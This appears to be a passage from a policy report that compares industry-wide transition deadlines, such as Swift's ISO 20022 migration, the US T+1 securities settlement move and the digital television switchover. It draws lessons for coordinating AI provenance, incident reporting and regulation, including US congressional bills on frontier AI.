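The exemption came only fourteen months before the deadline, but it was easy to limit because everyone knew what the fault was and when it would occur. AI safety has no such boundary. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, instead lists the risks it would cover, including theft of models by hostile states, help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control. AIP's bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version.

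The Senate bill would protect companies that exchange information and assistance about a listed risk. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided that the companies first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need its approval. In a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Unlike the 1998 exemption, this one has no expiry date.

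The sponsors say the bill would fill a gap. An existing law shields companies that share cyber threat information, but the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) argues that no equivalent exists for threats to AI. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that the existing law's long-term renewal was stuck. The bill would help least with the shared measures that companies most need to adopt on the same date. It would protect reports of incidents involving a listed risk. Misleading images are not on the list, so a pact on content provenance would generally get no protection, and agent identity would qualify only where it related to a listed risk such as loss of control.

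The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for something broader, an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown of development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned their sincerity in asking for safety regulation and antitrust relief at the same time. A lawsuit filed in September, described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), alleges that the four companies had already coordinated a slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers. A convenor of a modest labelling standard would be wise to keep it separate from this dispute.

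### Who has power over AI developers?

No single company has the power over AI developers that browser makers have over certificate authorities. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power that developers need, and could make a safety protocol a condition of service. But they also invest in leading developers and sell AI models themselves. Refusing a major customer would cost them revenue and expose them to accusations of holding back a competitor. They also have little control over models that developers have released for anyone to download and run.

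App stores are better placed for consumer products. Apple and Google review apps before distributing them, and since November 2025 Apple's rules have required apps to disclose when they share personal data with outside AI services and to get the user's permission. A similar rule could require image apps to attach Content Credentials, which are signed provenance records that follow an industry standard. That rule would not cover services that people use through a website or that companies connect directly to their own software. Browsers could display provenance records for many of those services, but for now they could not block media that lack the records, because that would remove most of the web's pictures.

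Large customers can act sooner than a legislature. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls government purchasing and funding the "power of the purse", as distinct from the power to make law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require independent audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. It also proposes that governments decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit cover. Insurers could then make poor practice more expensive by charging more to developers that fail audits, but only if they have data on losses, which is one reason to have a common incident reporting format first.

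A purchasing requirement must also be definite enough for a buyer to check. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation included a test that companies would have to pass before selling to the government, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the test relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. Content Credentials are easier to put in a contract because a buyer can check whether a file has them.

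The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, can convene leading developers to draft a format and propose a date, as the Internet Society did for IPv6. But it has no service to withhold from a developer that ignores the date. National governments have the widest reach, and the US executive branch is already using it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also described the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

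### The three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 there were three serious proposals for a federal law on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compared what else each would do.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would check models | What a regulator could require |
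|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and specified levels of human oversight |

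The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of these, and the only one with a Republican backer. It would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally and before release, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists mandatory incident reporting and civil penalties. These could give a common reporting format the legal force needed to prevent free-riding. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months, which means the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

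None of the three would override stronger state laws, though a federal draft from June would have suspended state rules on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office listed part of California's content watermarking law among those affected. A company preparing for a state deadline had reason to wait while such a proposal was under consideration.

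Frontier laws also cover few of the companies that a provenance rule needs to cover. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A small image generator trained with far less computing can make a convincing fake, so the labelling laws of the EU, China and California are more relevant to provenance.

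### Whose interests does the standard serve?

A company with the power to impose a standard can choose one that suits itself, as the US card networks did in 2015. They let banks issue chip cards that needed only a signature. The chips reduced counterfeiting, but merchants had wanted customers to enter a PIN, which stops a thief from using a stolen card. A PIN requirement threatened the networks' fees because, as merchants noted, PIN payments could often be routed over cheaper competing networks.

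Critics expect the same from AI companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, asked the Senate for binding government standards because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". A month later, a leak revealed a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Anthropic responded that it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

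These are good reasons not to let companies decide alone what counts as safe, but weaker reasons to do without gatekeepers, because the certificate and email rules achieved in a few years what voluntary adoption had not. Those rules also had some protection against abuse, since the technical specifications were public, outsiders could check whether a certificate or message complied, and Google's own certificates and bulk mail had to meet the same requirements.

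Even so, Google gave itself a special role in Certificate Transparency. For several years Chrome generally required at least one receipt from a log that Google ran, which made every certificate authority depend on Google's service. Google dropped that condition in 2022, once there were enough other reliable logs. An AI provenance rule could avoid this dependence from the start by letting any qualified organisation issue the signing certificates and having a body independent of the gatekeeper decide who qualifies.

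## Why do some deadlines hold while others are postponed?

A gatekeeper that can refuse service may still postpone its own deadline. Swift, a cooperative owned by its member institutions, runs the network through which banks send each other cross-border payment instructions. More than 11,500 institutions use it, and a bank has few other ways to reach so many others. In November 2025 Swift stopped delivering payment instructions in its old format, on the date it had set years before. In August 2026 it postponed a second deadline, for how banks write addresses, less than three months before it was due to take effect. The network and most of its participants were the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference.

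### The end of the MT format

Banks had sent payments over Swift in the MT format since the 1970s. An MT message is a short list of numbered fields, many of which hold free text. The format's replacement, the international standard ISO 20022, labels each piece of information separately, so a computer can find the payer's country, for example, without interpreting free text.

Swift's members chose the new standard in 2018 and planned a coexistence period from November 2021 to November 2025. In 2020 Swift postponed the start to late 2022 after banks asked for more time. It later postponed it again, to March 2023, because the European Central Bank had delayed a related change to its own payment system. The end date didn't change, so the coexistence period shrank from four years to 32 months.

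Adoption was slow for most of that time. *Swift's line in the sand for a new payment message*, in American Banker, reported that under 34 per cent of banks were ready in December 2024. The new format carried 54 per cent of payment instructions in August 2025, and Swift's *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments* (2025) reported an average of just over 60 per cent for September. The old format ended on Saturday 22 November. Swift's *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022* (2025) reported that 97 per cent of instructions were in the new format on the following Monday.

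Many banks must have had the new format working, or nearly so, and waited for the deadline to use it, because banks that began work in September couldn't have produced a rise of more than 35 points in about two months. The delay caused few problems for those that waited, since the old format still reached everyone.

Swift did not expect every bank to be ready, and it built a contingency processing service for those that were not. Swift's *ISO 20022 end of coexistence* (2025), a presentation for members, shows how it works:

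1. A late bank sends an MT message as before.
2. The network checks it against extra rules that identify messages it can convert.
3. If the message passes, the network translates it into ISO 20022 using published mapping rules and delivers it.
4. If it fails, the network returns it, and the bank has to repair and resend it. Swift cannot see the details of the payment, so it cannot help to find the fault.

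A separate service helps banks that can't yet read the new format by enclosing an MT copy in each ISO 20022 message they receive. Swift encouraged receivers that no longer needed the copy to opt out before the end of 2025, but conversion remained mandatory for senders of old-format messages. Swift began charging for both services in January 2026, about six weeks after the switch, and warned that the charges could rise. It also withdrew five less common types of MT payment message, and the network now rejects them.

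The 3 per cent of instructions still in the old format on that Monday came to roughly 130,000 a day, if total traffic was about the same as in August. Conversion let Swift keep the date and still deliver most of these payments. Otherwise it would have had to reject them or let the old format continue. By August 2026 the new format's share had passed 98 per cent. The remainder may take a long time to disappear. Gareth Lodge, an analyst at the research firm Celent, told American Banker before the switch that the conversion service would be difficult to turn off.

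### The address deadline

Conversion also left a problem, because an address written as free text in an MT message stays free text when the network translates the message to ISO 20022. The new standard has separate fields for town, country and street, but it also allowed banks to keep using free text.

PMPG (2026), an industry group that advises on payment practice, gives the example of an address written on one line, "HOOGSTRAAT 6, 1000 BRUSSELS, BELGIUM". A person can easily see that Brussels is the town, but a program has to work it out. In a hybrid address, Brussels and the country code BE have their own fields, and the street can stay as text. A fully structured address also puts the street and number in separate fields. Banks want the change partly because they check each payment against sanctions lists, and an unlabelled place name can cause a false match or hide a real one.

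Swift's members decided in 2023 to end free-text addresses in payment messages, and the deadline became 14 November 2026. After that, the network would reject most payment messages without the town and country in dedicated fields. In March 2026 about 65 per cent of payment messages still contained free-text addresses. Thomas Delaet, Swift's chief product officer, called for faster work, and Swift's *ISO 20022 milestone for November 2026* (2026) told members that "the November deadline must be adhered to". It explained that Swift could not build a contingency service for late banks because address information "must be sourced at origin".

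Little changed in the following months. Swift's *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments* (2026) reported that in April 61.2 per cent of payments had a free-text address for the payer and 62.9 per cent had one for the recipient. The June figures were 60.1 and 61.4 per cent, according to *More time to get address data right* (2026) by IntellectEU, which sells address software.

On 27 August, Swift (2026) deferred the requirement, along with every other payments change planned for November. It explained that large parts of the industry in all regions could not comply and that several national banking communities had formally asked for more time. It promised an update on the timetable by December, but there was no public sign of a new date as of 5 December 2026.

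Other operators that had tied their changes to Swift's responded in different ways. Federal Reserve Financial Services moved the matching release of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, to November 2027 (*Important notice*, 2026). The Bank of England currently expects a 12-month delay, subject to confirmation (*ISO 20022* page). The Eurosystem, which runs the euro's payment systems, delayed its November releases by only two weeks, to 28 November, according to a notice reproduced in Clearstream's *T2S and CEU Releases* (2026). It is unclear whether these releases still included an end to free-text addresses.

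### Could the network have fixed the addresses?

Swift's explanation in March depends on a distinction that matters for any synchronised transition, between data that can be converted in transit and data that must be supplied at origin. A fixed rule can convert data in transit if the old message already contains the information required for the new form. If the old message omits that information or states it ambiguously, only the sender or the sender's customer can supply it.

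The distinction affects whether anyone believes a deadline. Swift sounded equally firm about both deadlines. Stephen Lindsay, its head of market infrastructures and standards, told American Banker in 2025 that Swift would deliver payment instructions only in ISO 20022 after the first date. Banks could believe that because conversion allowed Swift to carry out the threat without stopping many payments. Carrying out the second threat at June's level of readiness would have meant rejecting about six in ten customer payments, so a bank that doubted Swift would do this had a good reason to delay its own work.

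Some of the addresses could have been converted. The Brussels line contains everything that the hybrid format requires, and in November 2025 Swift released a free AI tool to extract the town and country from lines like it. But the network had no rule that would always give the right answer. "Georgia" at the end of an address could be a country or an American state, and some addresses leave out the country altogether. Swift's contingency service can't make such judgements because it applies mapping rules without regard to a message's content. A wrong guess could also let a payment get past a sanctions check. A bank is better placed to use the tool because it can compare the result with its own records or ask the customer.

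Comparing debtor and creditor addresses is a better test of whether collecting data from corporate clients was the main obstacle. A bank normally has the address of its own customer, the debtor, because it has to check who its customers are. It often has no address for the payee, the creditor. A company making payments has to collect that address from its supplier, store it and pass it on. If that collection were the main obstacle, banks should have been much further behind with creditor addresses than with debtor addresses. In June the two differed by 1.3 percentage points, so banks were almost as far behind with addresses that they should already have had.

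Payment Expert's *Banks warned not to slow ISO 20022 preparations following delay* reported similar findings from a survey of 308 senior payments staff in Europe and North America by RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy. On average, 32 per cent of their institutions' customer address records were unstructured. That is about half the share that Swift found in payments, though the comparison is rough because the survey covered records in two regions and Swift's figure covers payments worldwide. Sixty per cent of institutions had gaps in the core banking systems that needed to handle the structured fields. Some banks may therefore have had usable addresses but no way to send them in the right form.

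The explanation is therefore only partly right. The network could not reliably repair an address in transit, so the work had to be done before the message was sent. But banks had to do much of that work internally, and waiting for clients was only part of the problem.

The same distinction applies to AI. A central body could translate a company's incident report into a common format, but it could not add the model version later if the company never recorded it. Content provenance and agent identity depend even more on what is recorded at the origin, because a website has nothing to convert when an image or an agent arrives without the information. Relying on conversion for firms that adopt late would therefore do little for either.

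### What else differed

Another advantage of the first deadline was that banks had more time to prepare, with 32 months in which they could use either format. For the second deadline, the easier way to comply was the hybrid address, which became available on Swift only in November 2025, twelve months before the deadline. American banks could not phase in hybrid addresses for the main parties to a payment before the deadline, because Fedwire did not accept them and planned to start with the November 2026 release. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *November 2027 Release Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that Fedwire will not accept them before the new date.

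The order of changes also helped the first deadline hold. By October 2025, the national payment systems that generate about 85 per cent of Swift traffic from such systems had made ISO 20022 available to their members. For the address change, important national systems planned to switch in the same month as Swift, so a problem in any of them could delay the rest.

The concentration of payment traffic may have mattered too. American Banker reported that the top 175 banks on Swift generated 86 per cent of payment messages, so a few large institutions could raise the adoption figure quickly, and Lindsay said that they were on track. In the address survey, however, one in five banks with over $250 billion in assets called the November date unrealistic, compared with 5 per cent of smaller banks. Older systems and more customers would make the work harder for a large bank, regardless of what the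 network could convert.

Banks may also have been tired of the programme. They had just finished one expensive change when Swift asked for another, and their staff and budgets were limited. Swift's members own it, so it is hard for Swift to insist on a date that many of them oppose.

These two cases do not show which causes mattered, because nearly all of them favoured the first deadline. They also do not show whether a contingency service would have prevented the postponement of the second. Swift might have had to process most of the world's address data through such a service, whereas the earlier one had to handle only about 3 per cent of instructions.

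### Three other American deadlines

The switch to digital television in the United States is the closest match to the end of the MT format. Congress required full-power stations to stop analogue broadcasts by 17 February 2009. An old television could still work with a converter box, and the government offered each household up to two $40 coupons towards the cost. In early January the coupon programme reached its spending limit and started a waiting list. The ratings company Nielsen estimated that 6.5 million households, or 5.7 per cent of those with television, were completely unready. Congress postponed the deadline to 12 June and provided up to $650 million more. More than a third of stations had switched by February anyway, and the rest met the new deadline.

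Positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically before certain collisions and derailments, took much longer. After a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in September 2008, Congress required the system by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain dangerous chemicals. Railways had to fit equipment to tracks and locomotives, get radio spectrum, and make their systems work together, because one company's trains run on another's track. As the date approached, they warned that they would stop carrying passengers and the chemicals rather than break the law. In October 2015 Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had installed their hardware and met other milestones. Nearly all of them needed the extra time. In late December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was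 working on all roughly 57,500 route miles where it was required.

ICD-10 is a set of codes that American doctors and hospitals use to record diagnoses, and insurers need the codes to pay claims. The US health department planned to replace the older ICD-9 on 1 October 2013. In 2012 it postponed the change by a year after doctors' groups complained about the burden, and in 2014 Congress added another year. The change took effect on 1 October 2015. Tables for converting the old codes could not supply detail that those codes lacked. For example, the old code for a broken forearm did not record which arm was broken, and the new one usually does, so someone who had examined the patient had to write it down.

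| Change | First firm deadline | Took effect | Could someone else convert what a late participant sent or used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of MT payments | 22 November 2025 | 22 November 2025 | Yes, the network |
| Structured addresses | 14 November 2026 | No new date by 5 December 2026 | Sometimes, but not reliably |
| US digital television | 17 February 2009 | 12 June 2009 | Yes, a box in the home |
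| Positive train control | 31 December 2015 | December 2020 | No |
| ICD-10 | 1 October 2013 | 1 October 2015 | Only in part |

One of the two changes with a workable converter was on time, and the other was four months late. Those without one were two and five years late, or have no date yet. This fits the explanation, but positive train control was also by far the hardest to build, and the television date slipped because there was not enough money for the converters. Converters therefore protect a deadline only if there are enough for everyone who turns out to need one.

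Fedwire's own move to ISO 20022 fits less well. Much of the data in its old messages could have been translated, but the Federal Reserve planned a one-day switch with no overlap. Finextra's *Federal Reserve delays ISO 20022 cutover by two years* reported that the date moved from November 2023 to 10 March 2025 because banks feared that the work would hold back FedNow, the Fed's new instant payment network. That delay had nothing to do with where the data came from. The Fed then moved the date to 14 July for customers and vendors who were not ready. PYMNTS's *FRFS Completes Implementation of ISO 20022 for Fedwire Funds Service* reported that the switch took place in a single day.

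A change without a converter can also still happen after its first deadline fails, as it did with ICD-10 and positive train control. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed not to refuse doctors' claims during the first year of ICD-10 just because a code was not specific enough, as long as it came from the right family of codes. In the first four weeks, Medicare rejected about 0.1 per cent of claims because of invalid ICD-10 codes, and its overall rate of refusals barely changed. Hybrid addresses are a similar concession, because they require only the town and country to be in separate fields.

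### Does a delay improve readiness?

Participants were clearly better prepared by the later date in the television, railway and ICD-10 cases. That alone does not show that delay was right, since they might have prepared just as quickly had the original date been kept. There is some evidence on this for television. The share of completely unready households fell from 5.7 per cent in January to about 2.5 per cent just before the June switch, then to under 1 per cent by the end of August, less than three months after analogue signals stopped. Losing the signal evidently got many of the remaining households to act. The delay still spared several million homes from losing their television while they waited for a coupon.

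Many healthcare organisations responded to the extra time by slowing or pausing their preparations. In a 2014 survey by WEDI, an industry group for health data exchange, about two-thirds of the providers that replied had done so because of the latest delay. The department estimated that the extra year would cost the industry between about $1 billion and $7 billion, partly because organisations that were ready had to maintain their old systems and retrain staff. The change went smoothly, but by then providers had also had more testing and the promise of leniency, so its success can't be attributed to the delay alone.

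The extension for positive train control was more demanding. Railways had to submit revised plans and report their progress every year, and they could get the last two years only by meeting the milestones. The law gave the regulator no power to extend the date beyond 2020. This probably made it harder for a railway to assume that it could wait without consequences, but the delay still led to deaths. In December 2017 a passenger train derailed at DuPont, Washington, killing three people, on a line where the system was not yet in operation. Investigators concluded that the system would have prevented the accident.

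Swift's deferral has already made work for the banks that were ready. RedCompass Labs' *Swift delays ISO 20022 structured address deadline* (2026) advises banks that had set their systems to reject free-text addresses to accept them again, because other banks may keep sending them. It also warns that a paused programme of contacting clients can take six to nine months to restart. The firm sells services for this work, but the warning is consistent with what happened in healthcare.

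The pace before the deferral suggests that twelve more months alone will not be enough. Between April and June, the share of payments with free-text addresses fell by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points a month. At that rate, a year's delay would remove only six to nine of the remaining 60 points. Meeting a new date would take a late surge like the one in 2025, which came when banks believed that the old format was about to stop working. They now have less reason to believe this about addresses, because banks that ignored the March warning avoided any penalty. AI companies have similarly seen the EU postpone some of its own AI deadlines. Some deadlines do hold, as when the American securities industry kept to its 2024 date for settling trades within one day. But after a postponement, a convenor has to give firms a new reason to believe the next date, such as milestones that they must meet to keep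 the extra time.

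## What do playbooks and test windows contribute?

On 28 May 2024 the American securities industry began settling most trades one business day after the trade instead of two. Settlement is when the buyer pays and the seller hands over the shares or bonds. The industry calls the new interval T+1, for trade date plus one. The organisers finished on time and published most of their plans, so the case is useful for studying what planning and testing add to a binding deadline.

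### From white paper to rule

The industry-owned Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) runs the central systems for settling American securities trades. One subsidiary, NSCC, clears virtually all trades between brokers in the securities concerned. It stands between buyer and seller and calculates the net amount each firm owes. Another, DTC, holds the securities and records who owns them.

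In February 2021 DTCC published a white paper that made the case for T+1. Two months later it announced a joint effort with SIFMA, the trade association for brokers and investment banks, and ICI, which represents investment funds. They set up a steering committee and a working group. DTCC's *Accelerating the U.S. Securities Settlement Cycle to T+1* (2021) reported that more than 800 specialists from over 160 firms had joined the working group, and that an average session had 175 to 250 participants. DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024), the organisers' own evaluation, puts the committee's start after December 2021. That must be a mistake, because the 2021 paper, published that month, already contains the committee's recommendations.

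The playbook came out in August 2022, before the industry had a final date. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, had proposed 31 March 2024, but several firms and associations asked for September instead, according to DTCC's *T+1 Test Approach* (2022). In February 2023 the SEC adopted the rule and chose 28 May 2024. This gave firms fifteen months' notice, about three months less than the firms and associations had requested. The date followed a public holiday, so firms had a three-day weekend to change their systems.

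### What the playbook asked of each firm

Much of the work concerned allocation and affirmation, two steps between a trade and its settlement. An investment manager often buys one block of shares for several funds, then allocates them by telling the broker how many go to each fund. The broker sends back the details, and the manager or its bank affirms the trade by agreeing that they are correct. Under T+2, firms could affirm a trade until 11.30 the next morning. That was too late for T+1, so the organisers moved the cut-off to 9 p.m. on the trade date and asked managers to send allocations by 7 p.m.

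Other firms had different tasks. The table gives the main ones, in New York time.

| Kind of firm | What the organisers asked it to do |
|---|---|
| Investment managers | Send allocations by 7 p.m. on the trade date, preferably through an automated system |
| Custodians, which hold securities for investors | Affirm clients' trades by 9 p.m. on the trade date |
| Prime brokers, which finance hedge funds and settle their trades | Amend contracts so that other brokers report trades the same evening, not the next morning |
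| Securities lenders | Recall lent shares by 11.59 p.m. on the trade date, where 3 p.m. the next day had been acceptable |
| Exchanges | Change the dates that decide which shareholders receive a dividend |
| Foreign investors and their banks | Work out how to obtain dollars a day sooner |

The playbook was 176 pages long, according to FTF News. Its companion, the *T+1 Securities Settlement Industry Implementation Workbook* (SIFMA and ICI, 2022), broke each task into steps. For trade affirmation, a firm had to list the systems involved, decide what to change, coordinate with outside parties, write a test plan, and schedule the change. Each step had blank columns for the staff and systems responsible.

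The workbook was voluntary and began with a sheet of baseline figures for the firm to fill in: the number of clients that did not send allocations on the trade date, the percentage of affirmations that came after 9 p.m. and the number of trades staff had to correct by hand each day. A firm that completed the sheet in 2022 would have known which of its clients were likely to cause trouble in 2024.

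### The double-settlement day

Shortening the settlement cycle by one day makes two days' trades settle on the same day. Monday 27 May was a holiday, so trades made on Friday 24 May under the old two-day rule were due on Wednesday 29 May. Trades made on Tuesday 28 May under the new one-day rule were due that same Wednesday. Firms therefore had to find the cash and securities for both days' trades at once, in the first week of using new procedures.

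SIFMA hosted a command centre from 24 to 31 May to deal with problems as they arose. It kept a telephone line open for more than 48 hours around the double-settlement day, and staff connected callers to the software supplier or DTCC team that could help. Firms from other countries that were switching at the same time joined the calls, and the organisers briefed regulators separately. DTCC considers the centre critical to the smooth transition. That is plausible, but DTCC's evaluation doesn't include the number of problems callers raised or how long they took to fix.

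### What the tests checked

DTCC opened its T+1 test system on 14 August 2023 and ran 21 cycles of about two weeks each. According to DTCC's *T+1 Test Approach* (2023), it loaded each firm's real holdings at the start of a cycle and deleted all unfinished test trades at the end, so a firm could start late or repeat a failed test. A second test system stayed on T+2 because firms still had to maintain their existing software. Participation was optional.

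A good test window should show whether firms can exchange information correctly, cope with the busiest day, handle errors and return to the old method if the new one fails. The American tests were strongest on exchanging information and handling errors.

A broker could send a test order to Nasdaq or Cboe, two exchange operators, and follow it through the clearing house to final settlement at DTC. This can reveal faults that a firm testing alone would miss, such as two systems calculating different settlement dates for the same trade. But DTCC also provided dummy trading partners and discouraged members from entering trades against one another without agreement, because an unexpected trade could spoil the other firm's test. A firm that tested only against a dummy could confirm that its own messages were valid, but not that its real partners were ready. DTCC's plan did not cover tests with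 customers and suppliers, so each firm had to arrange its own. Content provenance would need similar tests between companies, because each company's software has to preserve the provenance record.

Between November 2023 and April 2024, DTCC scheduled four rehearsals of the double-settlement day, when load would peak. The January rehearsal included a Monday holiday, as the real weekend would. For each rehearsal, DTCC copied Friday's actual trades into the test system and combined them with test trades from the next business day. Two more rehearsals covered bank holidays when markets stay open. These holidays would keep producing double-settlement days after the switch.

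These rehearsals tested the dates and calculations more thoroughly than the volume, because half of the trades were whatever the participants chose to submit. The 2022 plan also left out DTC's risk controls, which can hold up a delivery if a firm would owe too much, on the grounds that T+1 did not affect them. That was true on an ordinary day, but a firm might be more likely to reach its limit on a day with twice the usual trades, and the tests could not have shown this in advance.

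DTCC chose some securities that would settle and others that would fail. It gave every participant 500 million units of the first kind and none of the second, so firms could see how their systems handled a delivery that did not arrive. The test system also enforced real cut-offs. Testing only successful trades would have missed the procedures that staff need most in the first week.

The industry concluded in 2022 that it could not return to two-day settlement (T+2) after the switch. Any firm with a problem would have to fix it while everyone else continued. Websites could try IPv6 for a day in 2011 and then turn it off, but a broker that went back to two days by itself would have missed its deliveries. Moving the whole market back would have required another coordinated change at almost no notice. This made the rehearsals and the command centre more important.

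DTCC's evaluation does not give the number of firms that tested, so readers cannot compare them with the firms that did not. That comparison would have been the most direct evidence of the tests' value.

### The results

The table's affirmation figures for particular groups are for January and the end of July 2024. The clearing-fund figures are averages for the three months before the switch and for the period after it.

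| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All trades affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date | 73% | Nearly 95% |
| Prime brokers' trades affirmed by then | 81% | 98% |
| Trades affirmed automatically by central matching | 92% | 96% |
| Trades that custodians or managers affirmed themselves | 51% | 88% |
| Clearing fund | $12.8 billion | $9.8 billion |

The failure rate is the share of deliveries not made on the day they are due. For trades that NSCC nets together, it was 1.9 per cent on the first day and averaged 2.12 per cent in July. For other deliveries at DTC, it averaged 3.31 per cent in July. DTCC describes both July rates as consistent with those under T+2. This is the best evidence that the move went well, since firms had half as much time to correct mistakes but did not miss more deliveries.

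The rise in affirmations is harder to interpret. In January a firm could still affirm the next morning without penalty, so the 73 per cent is the share of trades that firms chose to affirm early, and some of the rest could probably have met the new cut-off. After the switch, a trade that missed the cut-off could no longer go to settlement automatically. The affirmation rate for trades in central matching had little room to rise. It rose much more for custodians and managers that affirmed trades themselves, though 12 per cent of their trades still missed the cut-off in July.

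The clearing fund is money that members deposit so that NSCC can cover its losses if one of them defaults. It fell by 23 per cent, or by 20 per cent compared with the month before the switch. Firms can use the money they no longer have to deposit elsewhere, which is a benefit of T+1. But the fall does not measure how well the transition was run, because a clearing house with fewer unsettled trades needs less protection in any case, and the fund also varies with trading volume and market volatility.

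DTCC, SIFMA and ICI evaluated a move they had organised themselves, so they had an incentive to present it as a success. Their report contains no estimate of what firms spent. Its failure and affirmation rates are averages for the whole market, which could hide serious problems at small or foreign firms.

Time zones made the change harder for foreign investors. The New York Stock Exchange closes at 10 p.m. in Paris. A French fund that bought American shares at the close had until midnight to arrange its dollars through CLS, the main system for settling currency trades safely, and until 3 a.m. to affirm the purchase. The organisers discussed a later CLS cut-off but found it could not be introduced before May 2024. DTCC reported that CLS volumes stayed in line with past trends and concluded that investors had adapted. This is reassuring about risk, but volumes would have been just as stable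 if funds had adapted by hiring night staff or buying dollars in advance. DTCC also acknowledged that the gap between T+1 markets and those still on T+2 was making operations harder.

Smaller firms had to check much the same list of systems and contracts as large ones, with fewer people. The free playbook saved them some of the work of figuring out what to change, but they still had to make the changes or wait for a supplier to do so.

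### Playbook, rule or clearing house?

The United States had a playbook, a binding rule and a central clearing house together, and its earlier moves to shorter settlement cycles do not help separate their effects. According to the final rule (SEC, 2023), the regulator acted in 1993 to cut the usual cycle from five days to three, effective in 1995, and cut it to two in 2017. NSCC was the clearing house each time. The 2017 move also had a playbook, regular industry calls and organised testing. That move took about five years. The move to T+1 took just over three, perhaps because the organisers could reuse much of the earlier plan. This history shows at most that an industry with a regulator and a central clearing house can meet such deadlines repeatedly.

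By January 2024 firms had had the playbook for seventeen months and the test system for five, yet custodians and managers were affirming only about half of their own trades by 9 p.m. Six months later, after the old cut-off had ended, the figure was 88 per cent. Banks sending payments through Swift had also waited for the old format to end. Advice and testing seem to have done little to change firms' daily practice before the deadline, but they probably mattered much more to whether firms could comply when it came.

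The rule also left details such as exact times to others. It required brokers to have written agreements or procedures designed to complete affirmations by the end of the trade date. DTC set the cut-off at 9 p.m., and the organisers set a 7 p.m. target for allocations, which left two hours to meet it. A regulator could have written these times into law, but a recommended time is much easier to change than a rule.

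The need for a nine-month test window is less clear. Canada moved a day before the United States, after four two-week test cycles. FX News Group's *Cboe Equities to support testing for move to T+1 clearing and settlement* listed the cycles as starting between January and April 2024. Mexico announced its move about six weeks ahead and Jamaica one week ahead, though their firms may have been preparing for longer. These are smaller markets, and DTCC did not report how their transitions went.

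### Europe's preparations for October 2027

The EU and the UK both plan to move to T+1 on 11 October 2027. The EU will have a binding rule and a detailed playbook, but it has no equivalent of DTCC. Its trades settle in many national and international depositories, under different local arrangements. If its move goes as smoothly as the American one, a single clearing house can't be essential, although Europe will also have been able to learn from the American move.

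In *Keynote speech*, Ross (2026), who chairs the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told firms that T+1 "cannot be delivered by regulation alone". An industry committee has published a roadmap, a handbook, a checklist and a testing plan, and it surveys firms on their progress. A coordination committee above it includes the industry chair and officials from ESMA, the European Commission and the European Central Bank. Ross asked firms to check that their clients, banks and suppliers were also ready, and to treat the 2027 tests as part of the work rather than a final check.

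The EU has also set two deadlines for the change, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes statement on T+1 preparations* (2026) explains. From 7 December 2026, firms must exchange allocations and confirmations faster and use international communication standards by default. The other requirements apply in October 2027. Societe Generale tells clients in *T+1 in Europe* that from the first date each allocation must also name the place of settlement, which matters far more with many depositories than with one. The earlier deadline could avoid a weakness of the American plan, in which nobody had to meet the earlier affirmation time until the switch itself, because European authorities will have ten months to see which firms are struggling.

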